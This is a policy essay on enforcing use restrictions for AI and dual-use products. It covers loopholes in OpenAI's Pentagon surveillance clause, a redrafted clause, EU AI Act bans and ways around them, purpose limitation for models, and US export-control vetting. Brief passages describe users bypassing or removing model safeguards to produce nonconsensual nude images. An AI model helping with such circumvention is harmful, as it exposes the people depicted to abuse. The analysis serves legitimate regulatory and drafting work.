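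The phrase "the Department understands" describes a belief rather than stating a rule, as "this limitation prohibits" would. Carson, playing an "evil" Pentagon lawyer, said the parties must have chosen the weaker wording for a reason. If the department's understanding changed, that lawyer could argue that purchased data was no longer covered. A law firm that Howard consulted gave the phrase some weight, because a court asks what both parties meant when they signed. Mowshowitz thought the phrase also justifies OpenAI in building filters based on its own interpretation.

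OpenAI's "shall not" is a promise, but other companies may have accepted weaker wording. According to a report in the Jerusalem Post that Reuters could not verify, Google's Pentagon contract describes the system as "not intended for" domestic mass surveillance and adds that it "should not be used" for this without appropriate human oversight. The contract reportedly also denies Google any right to veto lawful operational decisions.

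The published terms don't define "surveillance." Carson's hostile lawyer would borrow a definition from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which the clause cites and which concerns intercepting communications. Under that definition, linking purchased records to names would be data analysis, not surveillance. Laperruque noted that the government has long said the same about searching messages it already holds under Section 702 of that Act. "Tracking" and "monitoring" are harder for the agency to avoid, but Carson's lawyer would say that both imply watching someone over time, so a single question about who visited a mosque in Tulsa and then booked a trip to New York would be neither. The strongest reply is that the amendment bans surveillance through the "use" of purchased data as well as its procurement. An agency uses data after acquiring it, so the ban has to cover some analysis.

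"Personal or identifiable information" has no published definition either. "Identifiable" normally includes records that someone could link to a person, which would cover the agency's file of advertising identifiers and coordinates. The agency's lawyers might still argue, weakly, that the file falls outside the ban until someone adds names. The term "U.S. persons" leaves a clearer gap, because under the surveillance statute it covers citizens and permanent residents but not a foreign student who attended the rally on a visa.

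An intelligence agency might get around the separate rule on such agencies by asking another office in the department to run the search. Laperruque asked what would prevent this, and what would happen in a task force that mixes intelligence staff with others. Carson doubted that the contract contained the rule at all.

### How "relevant" came to cover everyone's phone records

The government has won approval for a bolder reading than those of Carson's imaginary lawyer, far-fetched as his may seem. Section 215 of the Patriot Act let the FBI ask a secret court to make companies hand over business records. The FBI had to show reasonable grounds to believe that the records were relevant to an authorised investigation, such as one into international terrorism. An ordinary reader would expect this to cover a suspect's phone records but not the whole country's. When Congress renewed the law in 2006,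 the Justice Department assured the public in a fact sheet that the court could not order companies to hand over irrelevant records.

Within months, the department had persuaded the court that nearly everyone's call records were relevant, even though almost none of the calls had anything to do with terrorism. It argued that some of the records would reveal terrorists' contacts, and that investigators could find those records only by searching the whole collection. The court accepted this argument in secret, after hearing only the government's side.

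The programme had begun after the attacks of September 2001, on the president's claimed authority alone, and later ran under Section 215 for about a decade. The public learned of it in 2013, when Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked documents about it. In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that "relevant" did not cover the bulk collection, and Congress ended it in the USA FREEDOM Act. The word did have some force, but nobody enforced it for nine years.

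The agency could make the same argument about its location file, claiming that the whole file serves a foreign-intelligence purpose because it includes foreign officers' phones. A drafter can block this argument by applying the test to each person instead of to the file. The agency would then need a foreign-intelligence reason to name each phone's owner, and the chance that the file may contain a spy would not qualify.

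### The drafter's choices

The most basic choice is whether to ban a purpose or a type of data. A ban on a purpose covers every kind of data, including kinds that don't exist yet, but it is rarely possible to prove from a log of searches why an analyst ran them. A ban on a type of data, such as a ban on analysing purchased location records of Americans, is much easier to check, but it blocks some harmless work and doesn't stop an agency from identifying protesters from photographs. A workable compromise is to ban an operation on a type of data and list the purposes for which it is allowed.

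A contract can also narrow the permission itself. In March 2026 the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the federal government, proposed a standard clause for AI contracts. According to the law firm Baker Botts, that draft gave the government an irrevocable licence for "any lawful Government purpose" and overrode conflicting commercial terms. After industry objected, the agency issued a June version that, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), limits the licence to the purposes and scope of work in each contract. That gives an auditor the short list of permitted purposes needed to prove a breach. However, the customer has to amend the contract for each new kind of work, and an entry as vague as "intelligence analysis" would make the list useless.

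Another choice is how much fault counts as a breach. Suppose the agency's filter misses 3 percent of 100,000 American phones in a search for foreign officers, so the search names 3,000 Americans. If the contract bans only intentional surveillance, the agency has probably not breached it, because it was not looking for Americans. If the ban covers knowing surveillance, the agency is in breach if it knew the filter was missing American phones. If it covers negligence, the agency is in breach if reasonable care would have fixed the filter. The law firm that Howard consulted was surprised that OpenAI's clause did not cover at least recklessness. A negligence standard gives the agency a reason to test its filters, but it also invites arguments about what care is reasonable, and an agency afraid of those arguments may avoid useful work.

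The burden of proof decides unclear cases, which are likely to be most cases. Normally the party that alleges a breach has to prove it. Here that is the provider, which may have seen a few requests and none of the agency's files. Shifting the burden to the agency makes sense because the agency holds the evidence. But the agency may be unable to explain an innocent search without revealing a source, so it should be allowed to explain it to an inspector with security clearance.

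Defining the banned use takes comparatively little effort and settles arguments about what the ban covers before anyone has a stake in the outcome. But a clever lawyer may find a way around the wording. A definition based on effects, such as linking a record to a person, is harder to evade than one that lists techniques.

Logging duties make the other terms enforceable, because without records neither side can prove whether those terms were followed. The log should record the data source, the reason for each search and any Americans it named, including those who appeared only in incidental results. However, a list of every American an agency has looked up is itself sensitive, so the contract should limit who may read it and how long the agency keeps it.

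An audit right lets someone compare the log with the agency's files. The provider's staff would be the most independent of the agency but the least acceptable to it. Toh and Mullins (2026) reported in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, objected to leaving the military's rules and policies in a company's hands. Using the agency's own inspector would avoid that objection, but the inspector works for the agency. A security-cleared inspector chosen by both sides is a reasonable compromise, particularly if that person can report breaches but cannot approve or stop operations.

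The ban also has to cover subcontractors. Tillipman warned that when another company builds the model into its own product, the terms that matter may be in a contract between the two companies. The June draft of the federal clause deals with this by giving separate duties to the model's developer, the company that hosts it, the one that adapts it and the one that delivers the finished product. This closes gaps but can burden small firms. Baker Botts pointed out that under the March draft, a 200-person company selling document analysis to the government would have had to vouch for an AI supplier whose standard terms it could not negotiate.

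OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the government broke the terms. Tillipman was less confident. Under ordinary federal contracts, a company in a dispute typically has to keep working and claim money later. Many AI deals reportedly use a more flexible form called an "other transaction", which gives the company only the termination rights it negotiated. Termination is also a drastic step, and a provider that ends a contract over an ambiguous clause may lose in court and owe damages. A right to suspend one kind of use is easier to exercise. The June draft requires the government to give a contractor written notice and a chance to fix the problem before terminating it for breaking the rules on biased AI. A provider could offer the agency the same protection.

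The contract should also state which term prevails if two conflict. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a contract document that called for models with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI and the Pentagon said that the document was a draft and that the final agreement omits the phrase, although a government lawyer had at first confirmed the document as final. If a contract contained both such a term and an exclusion, the agency could call each refusal a breach.

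### A redrafted clause

For the agency with the location file, a stronger clause could read:

1. The Agency may use the System only for the foreign-intelligence tasks listed in Annex A.
2. The Agency shall not use the System, or code that the System has written, to identify, locate or profile a protected person from commercially acquired data. This ban applies even where the law allows the use, now or later, and prevails over every other term.
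3. To "identify" a person means to link a record to a name, a home or any other detail that singles the person out, in one search or in several. A "protected person" is a US citizen or permanent resident anywhere, or anyone in the United States. "Commercially acquired data" includes data that another body bought, and records that carry a device number instead of a name.
4. The Agency may nevertheless (a) check whether a device is in the United States in order to remove it from a search, and (b) identify the owner of a single device if its oversight office has approved, in advance and in writing, a foreign-intelligence reason specific to that device.
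5. The Agency breaches clause 2 if it identifies a protected person on purpose or for want of reasonable care. If it does so despite reasonable care, it shall delete the result and log the event within five days.
6. The Agency shall log the data source, reason and approval for each search. If a search has identified a protected person, the Agency must show that clause 4 or the second sentence of clause 5 applies.
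7. A cleared inspector whom both parties accept may compare the logs with the Agency's files, and shall report any breach to both parties.
8. The Agency shall impose these terms on its contractors, and shall not run searches for any body that this contract does not cover.
9. If the inspector reports a breach, the Provider may suspend the use concerned at once. It may end the contract if the Agency has not corrected the breach within 30 days of written notice, or commits another.

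Under this clause, the analyst could not lawfully produce the list of people at the rally without a separate approved reason for each phone. Nobody would need to decide whether the search was "surveillance", because the ban doesn't use the word. Splitting the work among three analysts or running the model's code on the agency's own computers would not get around the ban, though only the inspector could discover either. The clause would allow the search for foreign officers at a naval base abroad.

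The clause would also block some legitimate work. If the officers had an unknown contact who might have been at the rally, the agency could not search the crowd for that person, because it would have no reason specific to any one phone. The parties could allow searches of small groups, but then an analyst could search the whole rally by dividing it into small groups. The clause also relies on the oversight office to reject invented reasons. The ban in clause 2 doesn't cover photographs that the agency collected itself, so only the task list in Annex A would restrict their use.

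A department that insists on "any lawful use" would probably reject clause 2 as written. The provider could then concede other points, such as accepting the agency's own inspector or counting only knowing violations as breaches. It should give up the definitions last. If the agency has no plans to identify Americans from purchased data, the definitions would barely restrict it, and without them an inspector would have no clear standard to check the logs against.

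## Writing the exclusion into law

A statute can impose an exclusion on every provider and customer, including those that would never have agreed to one in a contract. The most detailed example is Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which bans a list of practices and applies to general-purpose systems as well as specialised ones. The Act calls an organisation that uses an AI system its *deployer*, which usually means the customer.

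### What each ban depends on

Eight of the bans have applied since February 2025. Nearly all cover both supplying a system and using it. The table below draws on the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), which explain how the Commission interprets Article 5 but do not bind the courts.

| Banned practice | What the ban depends on | Exception or limit that invites relabelling |
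|---|---|---|
| Manipulative or deceptive techniques | Objective or effect, plus likely significant harm | Lawful persuasion |
| Exploiting age, disability or poverty | Objective or effect, plus likely significant harm | Lawful persuasion |
| Social scoring | Effect: unjustified or unrelated bad treatment | Legitimate scoring, such as credit checks |
| Predicting that a person will commit a crime | Purpose, and a method that relies solely on profiling | Support for a human assessment based on facts |
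| Building facial recognition databases | Operation: untargeted scraping of faces | Databases that identify nobody |
| Inferring emotions at work or in education | Operation and setting | Medical or safety reasons |
| Inferring race, politics, religion or sexuality from biometric data | Operation | Labelling or filtering lawfully acquired data |
| Live biometric identification in public places | Purpose: law enforcement | Searches for certain victims, threats and suspects |

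A ban that depends on a system's effects is the hardest to evade by relabelling what the system does. Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, a summary by lawyers at Covington, gives the Commission's example of an insurer that uses people's spending and financial information to decide who may buy life insurance. The ban on social scoring concerns how the insurer treats applicants, so calling the calculation risk assessment would not by itself exempt it. But an authority has to show what the system did to people, or was likely to do, and the evidence may emerge only after the harm.

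The ban on crime prediction is easier to get around. According to the Commission, a company that profiles customers to protect its own business falls outside the ban if it isn't trying to predict a specific crime. A bank could run the same calculation for either purpose. The word "solely" creates another loophole, because a police force could have an officer add one fact to each score. The fact must be objective, verifiable and directly linked to criminal activity, but an authority would still have to determine whether it affected the officer's decision.

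The exceptions for live biometric identification also depend on purpose, but the police need approval from a court or an independent authority, so someone other than the user examines the declared purpose, normally before the search.

Article 5 does not ban linking location records to names, so an agency that searched for people at a rally would not break it. Intelligence agencies also have a broader exemption, because the Act does not apply to systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Commission reads this exclusion as depending on the purpose, not on who is using the system. An intelligence agency may therefore use live facial recognition on a crowd for national security, while a police force watching the same crowd for public order has to comply with Article 5. If the agency lends its system to the police, the Act applies to their use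 of it. The EU's Court of Justice has tied "national security" to activities that could seriously destabilise a country, such as terrorism. A peaceful march falls far short of that, but someone would have to find out about the search before they could challenge the national security label.

### Emotion recognition for "medical or safety reasons"

Suppose a call centre wants software that shows managers which workers sound angry or bored. Article 5 bans this, so the company describes it as a wellbeing programme and claims the exception for medical or safety reasons.

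The Commission anticipated that move in its guidelines. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* explains that the exception doesn't cover monitoring stress or burnout. Therapeutic uses qualify only if the product is a medical device with the CE mark, which is the manufacturer's declaration that the product meets EU rules. "Safety" means protecting life and health, so preventing theft or fraud doesn't count. The employer must have an explicit need and may not reuse the data for anything else. The Commission also treats "attitude" as equivalent to emotion, so relabeling emotions as attitudes doesn't avoid the ban.

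The call centre may still analyse its customers' emotions, and a system that processes their speech usually picks up the workers' speech too. The Commission says that in such cases employees must not be tracked and there must be sufficient safeguards, which gives an inspector little to check. The Future of Privacy Forum also found it unclear whether the ban covers a product that detects emotions only as a secondary function, such as software for transcribing meetings.

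The ban covers only inferences from biometric data, such as a voice or a face, and the Commission has confirmed that it does not cover inferring emotions from written text. This is the largest gap for general-purpose language models, because a manager can paste a team's emails into a chatbot and ask who seems resentful.

An employer that qualifies for the exception must treat the software as a *high-risk* system, which is subject to demanding rules on matters such as documentation and human oversight. These rules will give employers less reason to claim the exception falsely, but they have little force for now because the EU has postponed them until December 2027 at the earliest.

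### What the provider of a general-purpose system must do

A provider cannot defend itself just by saying that its system has many uses. The Commission expects providers not to release any system, including a general-purpose one, that is "reasonably likely" to behave or be directly used in a banned way. More than a billion people use AI, so somebody will almost certainly try each banned use on any popular model. "Reasonably likely" therefore presumably means likely despite the provider's safeguards.

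Wilson Sonsini's *EU Commission Issues Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Under EU AI Act* (2025) lists the fairly ordinary precautions expected of providers: technical safeguards, user controls, restrictions on use, instructions on oversight, and terms that clearly exclude the banned practices. The law firm Freshfields notes that customers may not bypass the provider's guardrails. The ban also binds customers when the provider's terms don't mention it, so an employer that infers its workers' emotions still breaks the law.

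OpenAI's *Complying with the EU AI Act’s Prohibited Practices Requirements* shows how a provider passes these bans on to its customers. It lists the eight practices in plain language, tells customers not to use OpenAI's services for them, and mentions "certain technical safeguards" without describing any. Its description of manipulative techniques is narrower than the law, because it includes only those "intended to" distort people's behaviour, while Article 5 also covers techniques that do so unintentionally. A customer who relied on the summary could think that good intentions were enough to comply. OpenAI does warn that the page is not legal advice.

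Nobody yet knows how much protection the authorities will demand. A year after the bans began to apply, the Future of Privacy Forum had found no announced enforcement action, and the power to enforce the bans was divided among many national bodies.

### When the customer changes the purpose

The Act defines a system's *intended purpose* by what its provider writes in the instructions, sales material and technical documents. A customer can change that purpose. If a college adapts a general chatbot to decide which applicants to admit, the chatbot becomes a high-risk system, and under Article 25 the college becomes its provider and takes on a provider's duties.

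The original provider stops being responsible for the adapted system but must help the college comply by handing over documents, explaining known failures and giving technical access for testing. It owes none of this help if it clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. One sentence in the terms therefore saves the provider a good deal of work even if it never checks what customers do, so providers have a reason to write exclusions but no reason to enforce them.

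Article 25 covers high-risk uses, not banned ones. A customer that uses a chatbot for a banned purpose therefore breaks Article 5 but gains no new legal status under Article 25. The original provider may also have broken Article 5 if the banned use was reasonably likely and the safeguards were poor.

### The ban on "nudification" apps

The European Parliament and the Council of the European Union added two more bans in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which began to apply on 2 December 2026. One ban covers realistic nude or sexual images, video and audio of identifiable people who have not consented, and the other covers child sexual abuse material.

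A provider breaks the ban by supplying a system intended to make such material. Even without that intent, a provider breaks the ban if the system's design or capabilities make the material "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to reliably prevent that outcome and to correct misuse. A deployer breaks the ban only if its purpose is to make such material.

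A seller might advertise an app as a virtual fitting room for swimwear. If the ban depended only on intended purpose, an authority would have to show that the advertising was a sham. Instead, a tester can upload photographs of clothed volunteers, make ordinary requests and count how often the app returns a realistic nude. If the app regularly does so and has no working filter, the ban applies regardless of how the seller describes it.

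Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026), in *Addition to the AI Act*, had argued for this focus on safeguards while the text was still under negotiation. They wrote for AlgorithmWatch, a human rights organisation that supported the ban. They worried that a ban on any system capable of producing the images would cover nearly all image generators, because no provider can rule out every trick for getting past a filter. They also wanted liability to fall on whoever removes a model's safeguards, not on the original developer.

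The final text largely follows this approach but leaves the hard cases open. Under its preamble, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. A filter that stops 99 percent of attempts would still let through 10,000 images on a service that receives a million attempts. It is just as unclear what "significant technical modification" means for models that anyone can download. If a hobbyist can remove the safeguards with an afternoon of extra training, the developer will argue that the modification was significant, and a victim's lawyer will dispute it. The Commission's 2025 guidelines don't resolve these questions because they don't cover the new bans, as Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, points out.

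The rule for deployers covers people who trick a well-guarded system into making a nude image, but not those who make one by accident or use a badly guarded system for something else. Purpose is relatively easy to prove here, because someone who uploads a colleague's photograph and asks for a nude version has few innocent explanations. The main one is that the colleague consented, which the image cannot show. Providers of systems made for nude images are therefore supposed to build in a reliable way to collect and demonstrate consent.

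The definition of a deployer leaves out people acting in a purely personal capacity. The Commission considers criminal activity never purely personal, so whether someone who makes an abusive image at home counts as a deployer may depend on whether making it is a crime in that country.

The same drafting would work badly for a ban on domestic surveillance. Any capable language model can link records to names, so this outcome is always foreseeable and reproducible, and compliance would depend entirely on the safeguards. A filter can recognise a nude image but not the purpose of a table of names, so legislators would have to require a different kind of safeguard, such as keeping certain databases disconnected from the model.

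### Avoiding the law without breaking it

Fines for breaking Article 5 run to €35 million or 7 percent of global revenue, so companies have good reason to obey its wording and, if they dislike the result, to look for ways around it. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) calls this "avoision", meaning conduct that is technically lawful but defeats the law's intent. It is more like purpose laundering done by stretching a definition than by lying. The paper sorts avoision into three tiers, based on whether a company tries to escape the Act's scope, claim an exemption, or move into a category with lighter duties.

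Their example for scope is a "human veneer". A company has its software give advice that a person is free to ignore, then argues that the software has no autonomy and so isn't an AI system under the Act. This argument is weaker than they suggest, because the Act's definition expressly includes systems that produce recommendations. A human veneer would be more useful for avoiding the ban on crime prediction, because an assessment that involves a person may no longer rely "solely" on profiling.

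Yew and colleagues point to the exemption for systems built solely for scientific research. A company could label a project as research while knowing that its data or models were likely to end up in products. They compare this to Japan's use of a research exemption in whaling rules to kill about 330 whales a year. The exemption for research systems also covers techniques banned under Article 5, so a laboratory may study subliminal manipulation that it could not sell. The exemption for open-source systems, by contrast, doesn't cover banned practices.

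In the example for categories, a company builds a tool for schools but presents it as a general-purpose model that happens to be useful in education, so it reaches the same classrooms with fewer duties. Article 5 would still apply, because it covers general-purpose systems too, but the company might avoid the high-risk rules.

Yew and colleagues presented these as hypotheses. The Act was new, they had little evidence of companies doing any of this, and most of their supporting evidence came from other industries. Their framework is probably most useful before a law passes, as a list of tactics that drafters can test the text against.

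### Mixed purposes in court

Some users have two purposes, one allowed and one banned. The US Supreme Court addressed this problem in *Maracich v. Spears* (2013). The Driver's Privacy Protection Act bars people from obtaining or using personal details from state motor vehicle records except for listed purposes. One of these is use in connection with litigation, including investigation before a lawsuit. Lawyers in South Carolina who were suing car dealers over fees obtained buyers' names and addresses from the state. They wrote to more than 34,000 buyers, inviting them to join the case.

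The letters served the lawsuit and also advertised for clients. The Court held, five to four, that the litigation exception does not permit soliciting clients. When a communication has both purposes, a court must decide whether solicitation was the *predominant purpose*. The majority sent the case back for the lower courts to decide this by looking at the letters objectively. The dissenters would have allowed them because the letters concerned a specific, existing lawsuit.

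The majority reasoned partly from the statute's separate exception for bulk marketing and solicitation, which requires the driver's consent. If lawyers could solicit under the litigation exception, they could ignore that condition. A legislator can therefore make a broad exception safer by writing a specific rule for the use people are most likely to try to fit under it.

Under the predominant-purpose test from *Maracich*, a court could ask which purpose mattered more when a search helps a permitted investigation slightly and a banned one a great deal. The audit method of Tschantz and colleagues could not handle that case.

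A court needs evidence to decide which purpose is predominant, however. The lawyers had revealed their purpose in letters inviting thousands of people to become clients, but an analyst's search contains no comparable statement. The result can also depend on how much conduct the court examines at once. Suppose an agency runs 100 searches on its location file, 60 for foreign officers and 40 for protesters. If the court judges them as one programme, the predominant purpose is foreign intelligence and all 100 pass. If it judges each search separately, the 40 for protesters fail. Even when applied correctly, the test allows a banned purpose as long as it is secondary.

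The AI Act is stricter where its exemptions require a system to serve national security "exclusively" or research as its "sole purpose". Under that wording, one additional purpose is enough to lose the exemption. The drawback is that an organisation loses it even if its second purpose is minor and harmless.

### Binding a model to its purpose

Under the principle of *purpose limitation* in European data protection law, an organisation that collects personal data for one purpose may not use it for an incompatible one. In *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI*, Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier proposed extending the principle to trained models.

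In a hypothetical case, a university hospital records psychiatric patients, with their consent, and trains a model to detect depression from a person's voice. An insurer obtains the model and runs it on recordings of people who phone to apply for cover. If the hospital has anonymised the model properly, data protection law doesn't restrict the transfer. The law does apply when the insurer analyses an applicant's voice, but applicants who refuse consent don't get insurance.

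Under the proposal, no one could train, use or transfer a model except for the purposes for which its training data was collected. A company that trains a model on somebody else's data would have to prove what those purposes were, even if the data is anonymous. Developers would also have to register any model that lends itself to high-risk reuse with a supervisory authority, even if they built it for a good cause.

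This could work well for a specialised model. The register would give an auditor a short list of permitted purposes. An insurer that held a model registered for medical care would have to explain why, and an inspector could settle most cases from documents without inferring anyone's motives. But limiting purposes would also stop other useful work. If the voice model turned out to detect early Parkinson's disease too, a hospital might need fresh consent from the original patients before using it for that. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier acknowledge that most writers consider purpose limitation incompatible with open-ended data research. They reply that limits on models would support such research by protecting its results from abuse.

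General-purpose models fit the scheme badly. Their training data includes text that millions of people wrote, almost never to train a model, so a strict reading would ban the models altogether. A looser reading would let the developer register a purpose such as "assisting users with text", which excludes nothing. Restricting transfers wouldn't help much either, because customers of an online service send requests to the model without ever receiving a copy.

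A more workable version would require registration of each adapted system but not of the underlying model. A hospital that tuned a general model for diagnosis would register that purpose, and an insurer that wanted to use the tuned model would need its own registration. This would not stop a customer from typing a banned request directly into the general model.

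## Vetting customers and their stated end use, with evidence from export controls

A customer who plans to break an exclusion will sign it anyway. The supplier's first chance to catch that customer is before the sale, and American export officials have decades of experience with this kind of vetting. They rely on *end-use controls*, rules that depend on what a buyer will do with a product and often on who the buyer is. Many of the products are *dual-use*, meaning they have both civilian and military applications. For example, a thermal camera can be used to find heat leaks in a factory or to locate soldiers in a field.

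### From the order to the licence

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs these controls. Suppose a company in Texas wants to sell thermal cameras to a distributor in India, which will resell them to factories. The company first looks the camera up on the Commerce Control List, which sorts products by their technical features. The camera's classification and destination usually settle whether the company needs a licence, before anyone has asked what the cameras will be used for.

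The company then has to consider the end use and the end user, either of which can make a licence necessary even for a product that isn't on the list. The rules cover work on missiles and on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, as well as military use in some countries. A separate Entity List names organisations that need a licence for most American goods. The Bureau of Industry and Security added 142 organisations to it in 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*.

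Most end-use rules apply only if the exporter knows about the banned use. The regulations define knowledge broadly to include awareness of a high probability that something is true, and officials can infer that awareness from a deliberate decision not to look. But under the Bureau's guidance, exporters may normally take a customer's word. They have to investigate only if they come across a *red flag*, a fact that makes the declared purpose doubtful.

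The Bureau's classic example of a red flag is a small bakery that orders sophisticated computers. Other red flags include a customer who declines routine installation and training, or who names a freight forwarder as the final destination. Corporate Compliance Insights advises exporters to look for unusual shipping routes, intermediaries in third countries and inconsistent descriptions of the end use. In its May 2025 guidance on AI chips, the Bureau added data centres that cannot show they have the electricity to run what they ordered. This red flag is particularly good because an adequate power supply is hard to fake. An exporter who sees a red flag must resolve it, apply for a licence or drop the sale.

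For many products the buyer also has to state the purpose in writing. For example, an exporter applying for a licence to ship more than $50,000 of goods to China generally needs an end-user statement from the Chinese commerce ministry. A dishonest buyer can easily sign a false statement, so the statement is mainly useful later, when an investigator can compare it with what the buyer did.

The licence application names the importer, the end user and the intended use. Officials from the Commerce, Defense, State and Energy departments review it, and if they doubt the buyer, they can order a visit, called a pre-licence check, before they decide. Nearly all of the vetting is done on paper, though. The Bureau carried out 54 pre-licence checks in fiscal year 2025 and processed about 30,500 applications in calendar year 2025, or roughly one check for every 565 applications.

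Officials deal with their remaining doubts by attaching conditions to licences. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 7,680 licences for countries such as China, India and Russia and found conditions on 99 percent of them (*Export Controls*, 2004). The Commerce Department had 54 standard conditions, including bans on military use and on connecting a computer to a wide-area network. It also wrote special ones, for instance that a buyer could use a chemical only to make pharmaceuticals.

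In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) published a rule setting conditions for exports to China of Nvidia's H200, a powerful AI chip, and similar chips. The exporter has to certify that the United States has enough of them, that making more for China won't take factory capacity from American customers, and that the buyer has shown adequate security procedures. An independent American laboratory must test the chip's performance. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the requirements also include know-your-customer checks and safeguards on remote access. Officials can check most of this before export, but none of it shows what the buyer will use the chips for.

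Paper vetting also delays honest exporters. The average application took 62 days in 2025. A July letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) blamed the Commerce Department's current leadership, noting that the average was 38 days in 2023 and that the department had lost about a fifth of its staff. But the average was already 60 days in 2024 by the Bureau of Industry and Security's own count, so most of the slowdown came before 2025. However, these averages leave out applications still waiting, and the letter cites reports of routine applications held indefinitely.

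### What happens after shipment

Once the goods have arrived, an American official may visit the buyer. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026), which dealt with Russia and Belarus, describes the procedure. A specialist searches shipping records, licences and intelligence for risky shipments and picks some to check. An export control officer arranges a visit, looks for the goods and recommends one of three ratings. "Favourable" means the buyer has the goods and is using them as the licence allows. "Unfavourable" means the officer found signs of a violation, such as goods that had gone to somebody else. "Unverified" means the officer could not finish, perhaps because the company refused entry or didn't exist at its address.

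The Bureau of Industry and Security completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, 1,786 of them after shipment. The year before, it completed just over 1,440 in 60 countries, according to its *Budget Estimates, Fiscal Year 2026* (2025). Its 12 officers stationed abroad did about 88 percent of the 2025 checks, or roughly 135 each, which is more than two a week. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027* describes a request for 40 more officers.

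The annual report omits how many of the 1,840 checks went badly. The best recent figures come from the inspector general's audit, which covered 676 checks related to Russia and Belarus in fiscal years 2022 and 2023. Officers rated 544 favourable, 38 (about 6 percent) unfavourable because they found signs of a violation, and 94 (about 14 percent) unverified because they couldn't tell either way. The State Department runs a similar programme for weapons, and just under a third of the cases it closed in fiscal year 2025 were unfavourable, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense Export Checks Find Compliance Improvements*.

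These percentages don't measure how often buyers in general cheat. Officials choose shipments that already look suspicious, which pushes the rate up, while buyers who hide a violation well get a favourable rating, which pushes it down. The combined 20 percent, which the Bureau cited as evidence that its checks work, is better evidence that the specialists can pick out doubtful buyers than that the checks deter cheating.

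Checks are also rare. A second audit, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026), counted 642 post-shipment checks on about 9.3 million exports to China and Hong Kong over five years, or one for every 14,600 exports. That ratio makes the coverage look worse than it is, because many exports, such as grain, don't need inspecting and most are outside the Bureau's authority, as the Bureau objected when the inspector general made a similar comparison for Russia. GAO's older comparison, which is fairer, found checks on 6 percent of the licences for countries of concern. How often inspectors must visit to deter cheating is a separate question of audit design.

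The Bureau often failed to act on what its officers found. Of the 642 checks in China and Hong Kong, 99 were still open in its computer system, some years later, and officers had never carried out 23 of those, which managers learned from the auditors. Specialists were also supposed to put every buyer with an unverified rating on an internal watch list, so that its next application would get a closer look. The Russia audit found that they left 15 off entirely and added another 19 only after the auditors asked. One buyer went unlisted for 706 days. During such a delay, a company that had refused an inspection could apply for another licence without triggering extra scrutiny.

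Congress now requires yearly reports on end-use checks and on licences for listed companies, as Akin's *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress* (2025) explains. The reports would be more useful if they gave the ratings from the checks as well as the number of checks.

### What an inspector can see

An inspector can check that a machine is in the right building and has the right serial number, but this doesn't always happen. Among the 428 checks that GAO reviewed, officials rated 62 favourable although no agent had seen the item. In one case they visited a Russian importer of thermal cameras, found that all but one of the cameras were with sales staff around the country, and accepted the company's word that it was following the conditions. In 104 cases they went to the importer's office instead of the end user's, yet rated more than half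 of those visits favourable.

Use is much harder to check than location. A machine tool that makes tractor parts on the day of the visit can make missile parts the next day. A row of AI servers looks the same whether it is training a model to translate or to pick targets, and the inspector usually has no right to read the files. Agents can ask about use, but GAO's auditors found that they often didn't. Nine of the 25 companies that the auditors contacted said that nobody had asked about or tried to verify their licence conditions. Most agents who answered a survey had no training in electronics or telecommunications, which made up most of what they inspected.

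Inspections worked better when a condition was technical and the inspectors knew the subject. In February 2003 the government gave a team of engineers a day's training on semiconductor manufacturing tools and sent them to China, where they examined the equipment and concluded that the buyer had kept to its conditions. The engineers were checking an observable limit used as a proxy for a purpose. A licence for such tools might, for example, limit how small the circuits can be, which an engineer can determine from the machine and its output.

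GAO also found that only five of the 25 companies had a copy of the licence conditions they were supposed to follow. The exporter was supposed to pass the conditions on but didn't have to do so in writing. When the auditors asked one Indian company for the conditions, it produced its sales contract instead.

Some buyers go further and stage the inspection. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people connected to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of servers to China through companies in Southeast Asia. They alleged that after the real servers had gone, the defendants set out thousands of dummies for inspectors to find. If that is true, even a careful officer who counted every machine would have given a favourable rating.

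### How TSMC's chips reached Huawei

The best-known recent failure of customer vetting involved Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes most of the world's advanced chips to other companies' designs. The United States put the Chinese technology company Huawei on the Entity List in 2019 and in 2020 extended the restriction to chips that foreign factories make with American technology. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei that year.

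Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, was not on the list. It was affiliated with Bitmain, which sells cryptocurrency mining machines, so it had a plausible reason to want advanced chips. TSMC made the chips Sophgo ordered.

In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian firm that analyzes electronics, took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B, an AI processor, and found a chip made by TSMC. TSMC told the US government and stopped shipping to Sophgo, whose order matched the chip in the Huawei processor. Sophgo said that it complied with the law and had never done business with Huawei, directly or indirectly. In November the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop supplying Chinese customers with certain advanced AI chips, and in January 2025 it put Sophgo on the Entity List.

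Lennart Heim, then a researcher at RAND, estimated that TSMC had made nearly three million chips to the design Sophgo ordered, and that most had probably gone to Huawei. Reuters reported in April 2025 that the American investigation could cost TSMC a billion dollars or more.

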